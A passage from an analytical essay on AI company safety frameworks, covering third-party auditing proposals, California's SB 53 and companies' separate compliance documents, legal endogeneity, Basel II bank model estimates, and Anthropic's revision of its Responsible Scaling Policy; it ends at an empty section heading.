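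Nearly all the audits that employers published were reassuring, with ratios above 0.8. This means that the tool selected people from one group more than four fifths as often as people from the most favoured group. Four fifths is a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may well have been fair, but an employer with a worse result had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply to its tool, so the published audits are poor evidence about hiring software in general. xAI similarly argued that its honesty threshold did not cover a coding model.

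In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years, which is unsurprising because applicants cannot complain about an unaudited tool they have never heard of. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance.

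The word "potential" matters, because some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful. Even so, the two sets of reviewers disagreed so widely that the department's clean results deserve little weight. The Comptroller had rechecked the regulator's work, as the engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' work in Gujarat. The problem came to light only because a second team reviewed the same companies.

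### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of private auditors for the companies with the most capable models. They argue that publishing more information will never be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would see that information under confidentiality agreements. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security, and how it makes safety decisions.

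The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The best current audits reach level 1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine a broader range of its risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

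A scale like this would help readers if auditors put the level in the first line of every report. Someone told that a company "passed an independent audit" could then see whether the auditor had inspected its records or taken its word. The scale could also mislead readers who mistake the level for a measure of the company's safety rather than the audit's thoroughness. A company could advertise its level 2 audit without mentioning what the auditor found.

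The paper warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and several of its proposed safeguards resemble the Gujarat reforms. It calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. To check the auditors themselves, it recommends independent studies of audit quality and a body modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

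The proposal is less definite about payment, and says only that people should urgently explore alternatives to having the company pay. Gujarat's experience suggests that payment deserves more attention. Its old system already had certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of being struck off, but auditors still reported what their clients wanted. The American oversight body has a similar limitation. Duflo and colleagues point out that the law that created it let it investigate and fine auditors, but they knew of no reform, in finance or elsewhere, that had fundamentally changed what auditors stood to gain or lose.

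Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas there are about a dozen frontier companies and few teams able to examine them. But a regulator could still pick the auditor from a short list, and the companies could pay into a common fund. Backchecks look easier, because a company can save the exact version of a model that the auditor tested and let a second team repeat some of the tests without warning the auditor. This would catch invented or careless results, but it would help less with the auditor's overall judgement, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a risk is acceptable.

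AI models also change faster than factories, so an audit may go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from a large auditing industry. This is a reason to examine closely how the proposal would control auditors, but less of a reason to doubt its criticisms of company self-reporting.

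A narrower idea is to have an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such reviews could work and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning them. It describes three increasingly ambitious versions, and the least demanding is very different from the most demanding.

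| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm with experts in the subject |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents plus internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| Method | Reads the framework as it stands | Turns the framework into detailed controls and checks each one |
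| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company is not complying | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review comes close to the audits Power described. Its public result would be the same whether the reviewer found perfect compliance or none, so outsiders could not use the announcement to decide anything. Managers might still learn something from the private findings. The review is defensible as a modest first attempt, provided the company does not present it to the public as assurance.

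A comprehensive review costs more and exposes more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by logging which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Interviews with staff are among the more useful sources because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. Others may keep quiet because they fear the consequences.

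These reviews are voluntary, but some states are making audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend on details that caused trouble elsewhere, especially who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work. It will also depend on which document the auditor reads, since Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate document for complying with California's SB 53.

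### Auditing a hollow framework

Even an honest, well-paid auditor with full access may certify very little. Suppose a framework says only, "We will assess severe risks before each release and apply appropriate safeguards." The auditor finds an assessment dated before the release, a list of safeguards, and a manager's signature confirming that they were appropriate. The company has followed its framework in full and can announce that independent auditors found complete compliance, which makes the framework sound much stronger than it is.

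Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risks. The objection is plainly right about compliance reviews done alone. They can detect policy–practice decoupling, but a company with means–ends decoupling will pass them.

However, many existing frameworks contain commitments that a reviewer could check. A reviewer could have enforced xAI's honesty threshold, and one with access to OpenAI's drafts could have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before the model went on sale. These reviews would have been useful even if the frameworks were inadequate in other ways.

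A compliance review can also expose empty commitments if the reviewer has to report them. To turn a framework into controls, the reviewer must decide what evidence would show that the company had broken each clause. There may be no such evidence for a clause that promises "appropriate safeguards". If the published summary listed the clauses that the company could not have failed, readers would know how much of the clean result to ignore, and the company would have a reason to rewrite those clauses. The list would add almost no work, because the reviewer has to do the analysis anyway.

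The fuller remedy is for auditors to also judge adequacy. Brundage and colleagues would have them measure companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and choose their own tests where necessary. Auditors could test whether a safeguard works, as inspectors do in some other industries. But best practice in a young industry may be little more than what the leading companies already do. The Gujarat auditors could compare their readings with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for most severe AI risks.

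An adequacy review has no set limit to measure against, so it rests on the auditor's judgement, and the auditor's independence matters more than in a compliance review. The colleges in Gujarat could expose a lenient auditor by measuring the same chimney again. It is much harder to prove that an expert was too lenient in calling a set of safeguards adequate, so a company that chooses its own auditor could pick a sympathetic one with little risk of exposure. A partial solution is to give two teams the same evidence, keep their conclusions apart until both have finished, and publish both. If the teams disagreed, readers would learn that the answer depended on whom the company had asked, though not which team was right.

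## When the law adopts the company's own paperwork

Judges, like auditors, sometimes have to decide whether an organization's precautions are adequate without a fixed standard. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that they often do this by looking at what organizations have already set up. A vague law then gradually comes to mean whatever the organizations it regulates have been doing. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's content comes from within the organizations it was supposed to control.

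### How an office procedure becomes legal evidence

Edelman developed the theory from American employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, but gives little guidance on how to show that they treat people fairly. Employers responded with measures outsiders could see, such as antiharassment policies, formal evaluations and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these as the proper way to comply, and the same measures spread from firm to firm.

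When workers sued, the employers' lawyers pointed to the structures as evidence of fair treatment, and judges began to accept that argument. Each such ruling gave other employers another reason to adopt the structures. Meyer and Rowan had explained why organizations adopt structures that make them look responsible. Edelman added that a structure adopted for appearances can acquire legal force.

Suppose a woman sues because her manager passed her over for promotion, and her employer replies that it has a grievance procedure she never used. One judge might take the procedure as a sign that the employer treats its staff fairly. Another might ask who runs the procedure and how many complaints it has upheld, and learn that the same manager decides every case.

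Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from the mere presence of a structure, such as a grievance procedure, that the employer had not discriminated. A judge who examined the procedure closely and found it fair would not be deferring in this sense.

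Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout, and when their legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe, such as a manager's intentions, rather than something personnel records would show, such as how many women the firm had promoted.

The study shows how judges reasoned, but not how often they were wrong. Court opinions contain no independent measure of discrimination comparable to the colleges' pollution readings in Gujarat, so some of the judges who deferred to employers may have reached the right result. Opinions also omit disputes that employers settled, and the kinds of cases that reached a judge may have changed over the 35 years. As more employers adopted grievance procedures, judges had more opportunities to defer to those procedures. The opinions contain little evidence about the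 earlier steps of the theory, such as why employers created the procedures.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, a follow-up study of federal opinions from the same period, found that employers did much better when judges relied on these structures uncritically. This suggests that deference affects outcomes, though employers with good procedures may also have had stronger cases. The theory also does not imply that structures adopted for show are always useless. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's 2016 book on the subject, leaves the question of when they might work to future research.

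### Where SB 53 departs from the theory

In Edelman's account, courts adopt company practice over decades, but California's legislature did so in one step. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its own framework. Several companies already had one, and when Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

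An employer could cite its grievance procedure in its own defense, whereas under SB 53 the state can seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework. That gives SB 53 an advantage over a law that merely rewards companies for having a policy. But the developer also decides how much it can be penalized for, because it can make compliance easy by promising very little.

Judges could still defer to companies when a framework is vague. Suppose a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards and the state sues because users got around them easily. A judge could ask experts whether the safeguards were ever likely to work, or could accept them as appropriate because the company's safety committee had approved them. The 2011 study gives reasons to expect either. Deference is more likely because the adequacy of a safeguard is hard to observe, but less likely because the plaintiff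 would be California's Attorney General, who has far more clout than a worker suing an employer.

Professionals are already helping to spread a standard form of compliance. METR (2025) has published a safety framework template that anyone may copy, based mainly on the EU Code of Practice and partly on METR's own comparison of company policies. If a developer used it to write a framework for California, existing company practice would become part of an enforceable document. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework. Still, a template can raise standards as well as spread weak ones. This one has a section on how effective the company's safeguards are, which a developer would have to fill in or deliberately delete.

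### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic already had a detailed safety framework, its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, when SB 53 passed. The company had cited that policy in its endorsement of the bill as an example of the practices the law would formalize. A reader could easily have concluded that the policy was about to become enforceable.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where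 that went beyond or differed from the law.

The voluntary policy in force at the time was version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It set four capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for AI that automates AI research. The lower weapons threshold required Anthropic to apply its "ASL-3" standards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. These standards required safeguards that withstood persistent attempts at misuse, and strong protection of the model's weights from non-state thieves.

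A model reached Anthropic's lower research threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. For such a model, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an evidence-backed argument that it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

Version 2.2 also put the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

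The table compares the two documents as they stood in December 2025. Its account of the legal document is based on Anthropic's description and on criticism from the Midas Project's Gallagher.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Voluntary | Written to comply with SB 53 |
| Risks | Weapons and automated AI research; cyberattacks under "ongoing assessment" | Cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control |
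| Thresholds | Four, each describing something a model can do | Tiers of capability for the risks it covers |
| Required safeguards | Particular standards for particular thresholds, though Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standards for the two higher ones | An explanation of the company's approach to mitigation; no binding mitigations, according to Gallagher |
| Room for discretion | Some, especially over interim measures and cyberattacks | Considerable: Gallagher calls the document vague and discretionary |

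Gallagher describes the legal document as "significantly thinner" and argues that Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The state could then enforce only the company's less detailed commitments. Anthropic says much of the document reflects practices it has followed for years.

These accounts are compatible, because a company can accurately describe what it does without promising to do it in any particular case. Part of the dispute depends on how a court would read such a description. If Anthropic writes that it uses a certain safeguard, a prosecutor could argue that it must keep using it until it amends the document, because the law requires the company to comply with its framework. The description might then bind Anthropic more than Gallagher expects. A general "approach" would be much harder to enforce, since the company could say that it had followed the approach and reached a different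 conclusion.

The voluntary policy was not always stricter either. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, and allowed Anthropic to test for that danger before or after releasing a model. If the company could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which left it to judge what was prompt and what was acceptable. Version 2.2 also excluded highly persuasive AI because the company thought the danger was not yet well enough understood. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, the legal framework covered harmful manipulation as well. The legal framework was therefore broader than the voluntary policy, even if it promised less about each risk.

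In December, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause development from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that it did not lower any of its existing safeguards. If a single document had served as both the voluntary policy and the SB 53 framework, the state could have enforced the promise until Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic could still have made the change, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

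### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI also has two documents. In May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The two documents share some definitions. For example, the second of the legal document's three tiers for chemical and biological threats is essentially the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework. The rules on release are also similar, since both prohibit OpenAI from deploying a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

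The Preparedness Framework and the legal framework differ more in the safeguards they require. The Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a clause in the Preparedness Framework that, on the group's reading, called for safeguards against misalignment. The legal framework does not tie any tier to a particular kind of safeguard. In it, OpenAI says that it uses "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to the model and how people will use it, and that it makes a "holistic" judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. A critic with only the legal framework could not have made the same accusation. OpenAI published that framework about three months after releasing the model, but the timing does not show that the dispute influenced the wording.

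OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for loss of control, but the company calls most of them exploratory and says they may change substantially. It has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can address better by monitoring models after release. Input from outside experts is optional.

Other passages are firmer, such as those where OpenAI describes encrypting its model weights, requiring more than one person to approve access to them, and keeping detailed logs. If an investigator found unencrypted weights, the company could hardly claim to have followed the framework. OpenAI also says that it treats a test result as the minimum a model can do and allows for the model being able to do more. Collman, Rogero and Brewer had criticized several companies' frameworks for not doing this adequately.

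Some of the vagueness has an innocent explanation. OpenAI uses the same document in Europe as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, and summaries leave things out. But in California the document is the framework itself, so European officials may be able to hold OpenAI to details that California's Attorney General cannot.

It is less clear whether Google, Meta and xAI have separate legal documents. METR's December 2025 list doesn't settle the question, because it shows one safety policy for each of them but also only one each for Anthropic and OpenAI. If xAI relies on its existing framework in California, the state could enforce that framework's numerical limit on how often a model may lie. If xAI has written a second document without the limit, exceeding it may have no consequence beyond some embarrassment.

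### Who should write the framework

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that nobody else knows enough to do it well. A legislator in 2023 could not have written the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, and any thresholds written into a statute then would probably be out of date now. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. According to a California Assembly analysis, Governor Newsom likewise wrote when he vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, that a framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

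California's legislators chose this approach knowingly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill to them as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. A company that can revise its framework in a few weeks can respond to a new danger long before a legislature could amend a law. It can also try a stricter rule that its rivals may later copy.

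A company has less reason to make specific promises once the state can enforce them. Its lawyers will ask why it should name a test score or a safeguard when "appropriate measures" would also satisfy the law. Gallagher makes a similar argument but also says that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions. If the fine is too small to make companies keep their promises, it also seems too small to explain why they would avoid making specific ones.

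A lawsuit harms a company beyond the fine, because the state could obtain internal messages about a dangerous model, and customers and investors would read about the case. A company can easily avoid that risk by promising less, whereas keeping a demanding promise might mean delaying a product worth far more than $1 million.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote detailed voluntary policies first and more general legal ones later, as they would if enforcement encouraged vagueness. But two companies are a small sample, and both had other reasons to write a second document, such as covering risks that their voluntary policies did not. Companies were also vague before anyone could enforce their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company it assessed scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe"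 or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Enforcement may therefore have given companies another reason to be vague, but it cannot have been the only one.

One remedy is to have someone other than the companies write the standards that auditors check them against. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. An AI standards board could update its rules faster than a legislature. But it would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies and might adopt their existing practices as its standards, much as personnel managers did in Edelman's account. Accountants also agree far more about how to measure a company's profits than AI researchers do about how to measure a model's danger.

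A more modest change would leave companies in charge of the content but set a minimum for its form. For every capability threshold, the law could require companies to name at least one result that would show a model had crossed it and at least one safeguard that would then be compulsory. This would give an auditor or a judge something definite to check. Anthropic itself said, when it endorsed SB 53, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. Companies could still set their thresholds too high, so a regulator would need the power to reject a framework.

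California could also require a company with two documents to list every safeguard that is in its voluntary policy but not its legal one, and explain each omission. Some explanations would be good, since a company might want to try a new test for a year before the state can penalize it for getting the test wrong. Companies might respond by making their voluntary policies vaguer too. Making every published safety policy enforceable would give them a much stronger incentive to do that, so a list of omissions is the safer way to begin.

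## Binding commitments change conduct and can distort findings

Some policies that begin as a formality later come to govern practice, which organization researchers call recoupling. It can start inside the organization, without a regulator or court forcing it.

### How a formality becomes real

*From Ritual to Reality* (2010), by the sociologist András Tilcsik, studies a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a procedure for allocating its budget by explicit, objective criteria. Its senior officials, who had made their careers under communism, did not believe in the procedure. They adopted it on paper and kept dividing the money at their own discretion.

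The agency still needed people who could run the procedure convincingly, so it recruited younger staff with suitable professional training. These recruits believed in the method, even though their superiors wanted them largely for show. As the older officials lost ground and people who favoured the procedure gained influence, the agency began to use it to allocate money. Hiring the recruits had therefore helped to end the arrangement the officials wanted to keep.

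Tilcsik studied a single agency, in a country where a generation of officials was losing its standing. His case shows that recoupling can happen, but not how often. AI companies also hire people who believe in the safety policies they help write. These people are more likely to change a company if its leaders promote them and let them delay a project. If leaders ignore them, they can easily leave for another employer, and the policies may remain a formality after they go.

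Public promises may also help. Companies often announce social and environmental goals that they have not reached, and Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended the habit in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). They argued that an ambitious statement can improve what a company does by giving employees an argument to use in meetings and critics a standard to hold the company to. If critics treat every gap between words and deeds as hypocrisy, companies will promise only what they already do.

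The same announcement can excuse inaction. A company that has promised to protect its models from foreign intelligence services "in time" can cite the promise when asked about security, and any praise it gets reduces the pressure to spend money on it. The buyback plans partly support this objection, since investors rewarded the announcements even when companies never followed through. A company is probably more likely to meet an aspiration if it has a deadline, a person responsible for meeting it, and an audience that will check.

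### When a finding is expensive

A company that misses an aspiration suffers some embarrassment, but a rule with serious consequences creates much stronger pressure, some of which falls on the people who make the findings. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors (Campbell's law). If a police force's funding depends on the share of burglaries it solves, detectives have a reason to persuade an arrested burglar to confess to crimes he did not commit.

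Suppose an AI company's framework requires a year's pause if a model completes 60% of a set of laboratory tasks, and the first count comes to 61%. The testers can avoid the pause without falsifying anything, by ruling that two half-correct answers do not count or deciding that one of the tasks was badly worded. They might never have looked at those answers again if the first count had been 58%. A test that was good at revealing danger becomes worse at it once a high score would hurt the company.

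Banking is a good place to look for this effect because borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare a bank's predictions with what happened.

### The use test for banks' own models

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, a bank needed the same capital for every ordinary company loan, about €8 for each €100 lent without collateral. That encouraged banks to make riskier loans, which earned more interest but needed no more capital. The second agreement, Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the requirement from their own estimates of risk. The most important estimate is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A bank that puts this at 0.38%, the median in German data, needs about €5.19 for each €100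 it lends without collateral.

The use test is meant to stop a bank from abusing this freedom by keeping a flattering model for the regulator and a realistic one for its own business. A firm may rely on its own risk model for regulatory purposes only if it also uses that model to run its business. The Basel II rule, quoted in the Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006), requires a bank's estimates to play "an essential role" in approving credit, managing risk, allocating capital and governing the bank. Estimates that a bank produces only to qualify for the rules are unacceptable. A bank may use somewhat different estimates for other purposes, such as pricing a long loan, but it must document the differences.

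The rule is based on the idea that a bank will keep an estimate accurate if it depends on it. If its loan officers price loans using an estimate that is too low, the bank loses money and has a reason to correct it. *BIS paper offers insight into the IRB use test* reports the principle that internal use should matter enough to create "continuous pressure". Hong Kong's bank supervisor, the HKMA, planned in *The Use Test for Internal Ratings-Based Approaches under Basel II* (2006) to let banks extend the use of their models in phases, because managers needed time to get used to them. Guidance from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) still covers the test.

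An equivalent rule for AI would let a company cite a risk assessment to a regulator only if its own managers used the same assessment to decide on releases. This would directly address ceremonial reports, but the German experience suggests that a company can rely heavily on a number in its own decisions even when the number is wrong.

### What happened to the estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied German loans between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years, within the same bank, estimates determined capital for some loans but not for others.

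This allowed a comparison between banks that lent to the same company in the same year, one under the new approach and the other still waiting for approval. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default, which is the same whichever bank estimates it. Estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that were not. For a typical borrower, correcting this gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

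For loans under the new approach, banks' estimates were also below the actual default rate in all five years. For loans still awaiting approval, the estimates were close to the default rate in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The table divides the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported risk and shows how much capital the banks would have needed if they had predicted defaults correctly.

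| Chance of default the bank reported | Actual default rate compared with reported | Capital per unsecured €100, using the bank's estimate | Capital per unsecured €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

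By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of the shortfall came from the loans that looked safest. The formula is steepest there, so lowering the estimate slightly reduces required capital the most. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower estimates than better-capitalized banks for the same borrower in the same year.

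This is hard to explain as an innocent forecasting error. Behn and colleagues worked out interest rates for a smaller set of loans and found that banks charged more on loans under the new approach, even to the same company in the same year. The banks apparently knew these loans were risky and priced them accordingly, while reporting lower risk to the supervisor.

Among loans under the new approach, those made in the year after the reform had estimates that fell further below the eventual default rate than those made in the year before. The banks were therefore not simply lowering the estimates on their old loans, which supervisors would have noticed. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, but some of its inputs are matters of opinion, such as the quality of a company's management. A loan officer who leaves out a doubt about the managers lowers the estimate without changing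 the model.

Part of the pattern has more innocent explanations. Every model underestimates the risk of some borrowers, and a bank will tend to win those borrowers' business because it offers them the best terms. Its new loans would then do worse than predicted even if everyone was honest. The approval rules may also have made the models too rigid, though the mismatch between capital and losses was worse under the version of the approach that left banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues think the banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, but do not accuse them of fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, which is closely related to Campbell's law.

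### What the banks' record means for safety rules

The study did not evaluate the use test separately, but it shows a limit of the rule. Before a supervisor approved a model, the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. That record came from a period when low estimates saved the bank no capital. Once low estimates did save capital, the bank's incentive changed and the record became a poor guide. Similarly, a test that has worked well as a research tool at an AI company may become less reliable when its result can stop a product.

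Outside approval did not solve the problem. Supervisors examined every model, but only one at a time, and they could not see the interest rates that revealed what the banks were doing. Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear even if supervisors supplied the models themselves. Comparing the models' estimates with actual defaults exposed the error, but AI regulators will rarely be able to make a similar comparison, because the disasters they most want to prevent have not happened. Banking has a similar problem with borrowers that rarely default. According to its *Credit risk* (2024), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed restricting banks' use of their own models for loans to such borrowers, including large companies and governments.

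None of this shows that banks should return to a flat charge, which had encouraged risky lending. The new rules did change behaviour in the intended direction, because banks that adopted them expanded lending most to borrowers they rated as safe, though those ratings were the least accurate. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the reform did more good than harm.

Basel III, the next agreement, kept the models but limited how far a bank can use them to reduce the capital it must hold. A limit like this reduces the temptation to skew a finding, because a favourable one lowers the requirement by less. Safety frameworks could set a similar minimum by requiring some safeguards for every powerful model, whatever its test results. They could also avoid thresholds where a small change in a score has very large consequences for the company.

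### What Anthropic's policy achieved

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, published a personal account of why he wanted the change.

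Karnofsky knows the policy unusually well, but he is not neutral. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and started pushing for the new version the following month. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He was defending his own work, and the change spares his employer a potentially very expensive obligation.

Karnofsky's clearest example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The policy required Anthropic to make its models hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved its present level of protection without something very like that requirement. The policy was the main reason researchers prioritized classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

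Building the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the model on their own platforms ran the same protections. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. The policy showed all of them that the company's leaders wanted this done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, followed up with each department.

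Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought these safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. If so, the report influenced decisions after its publication, which most documents released at launch cannot do.

The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. But staff disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky worries that the emphasis on weights drew effort away from more ordinary security work. He is also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worthwhile. These doubts make his account more credible, but nobody can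 observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

### The pressure to find nothing

The next level was much harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. The policy was generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to achieve this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that it would have much the same effect. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

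He says this put Anthropic under enormous pressure to conclude in its risk assessments that a model lacked the ability, or that safeguards were on course to be good enough. A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account is much weaker evidence than the German loan data. He reports feeling pressure but gives no example of a finding that it altered, and he uses it to argue for a change he already wanted. But the admission hurts Anthropic by giving outsiders a reason to doubt the company's earlier reassurances, and the pressure he describes is what Campbell's law predicts.

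Anthropic accepted at least one unwelcome conclusion on uncertain evidence. In May 2025 it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, and after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky said there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It helped that the policy put the burden of proof on the company, and that the safeguards, though difficult, were achievable. The pressure Karnofsky describes became severe when the consequence was a pause.

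Karnofsky concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This is sensible advice for getting work done, but the most dangerous models may need safeguards that no company can build quickly. A policy that commits a company only to achievable goals will bind it least on those models.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics saw version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as abandoning a binding promise. The company had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that a unilateral pause was never one of his main goals. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

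The policy also contained an escape clause. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and covered any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The critics therefore have a stronger case under the first version, from 2023, than under the one in force when Anthropic dropped the promise.

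Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the clause later if necessary. It had said that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Karnofsky thought using the clause would have alarmed nobody, because a company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. He also feared that other companies would learn to discard their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. They could draw the same lesson from the revision, but Anthropic made that change openly and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute. Outsiders could not do this if a company quietly persuaded itself against a finding.

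GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow. But they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. They pointed out that if the real problem is competition between companies, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds all of them.

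### What the risk reports and roadmap keep

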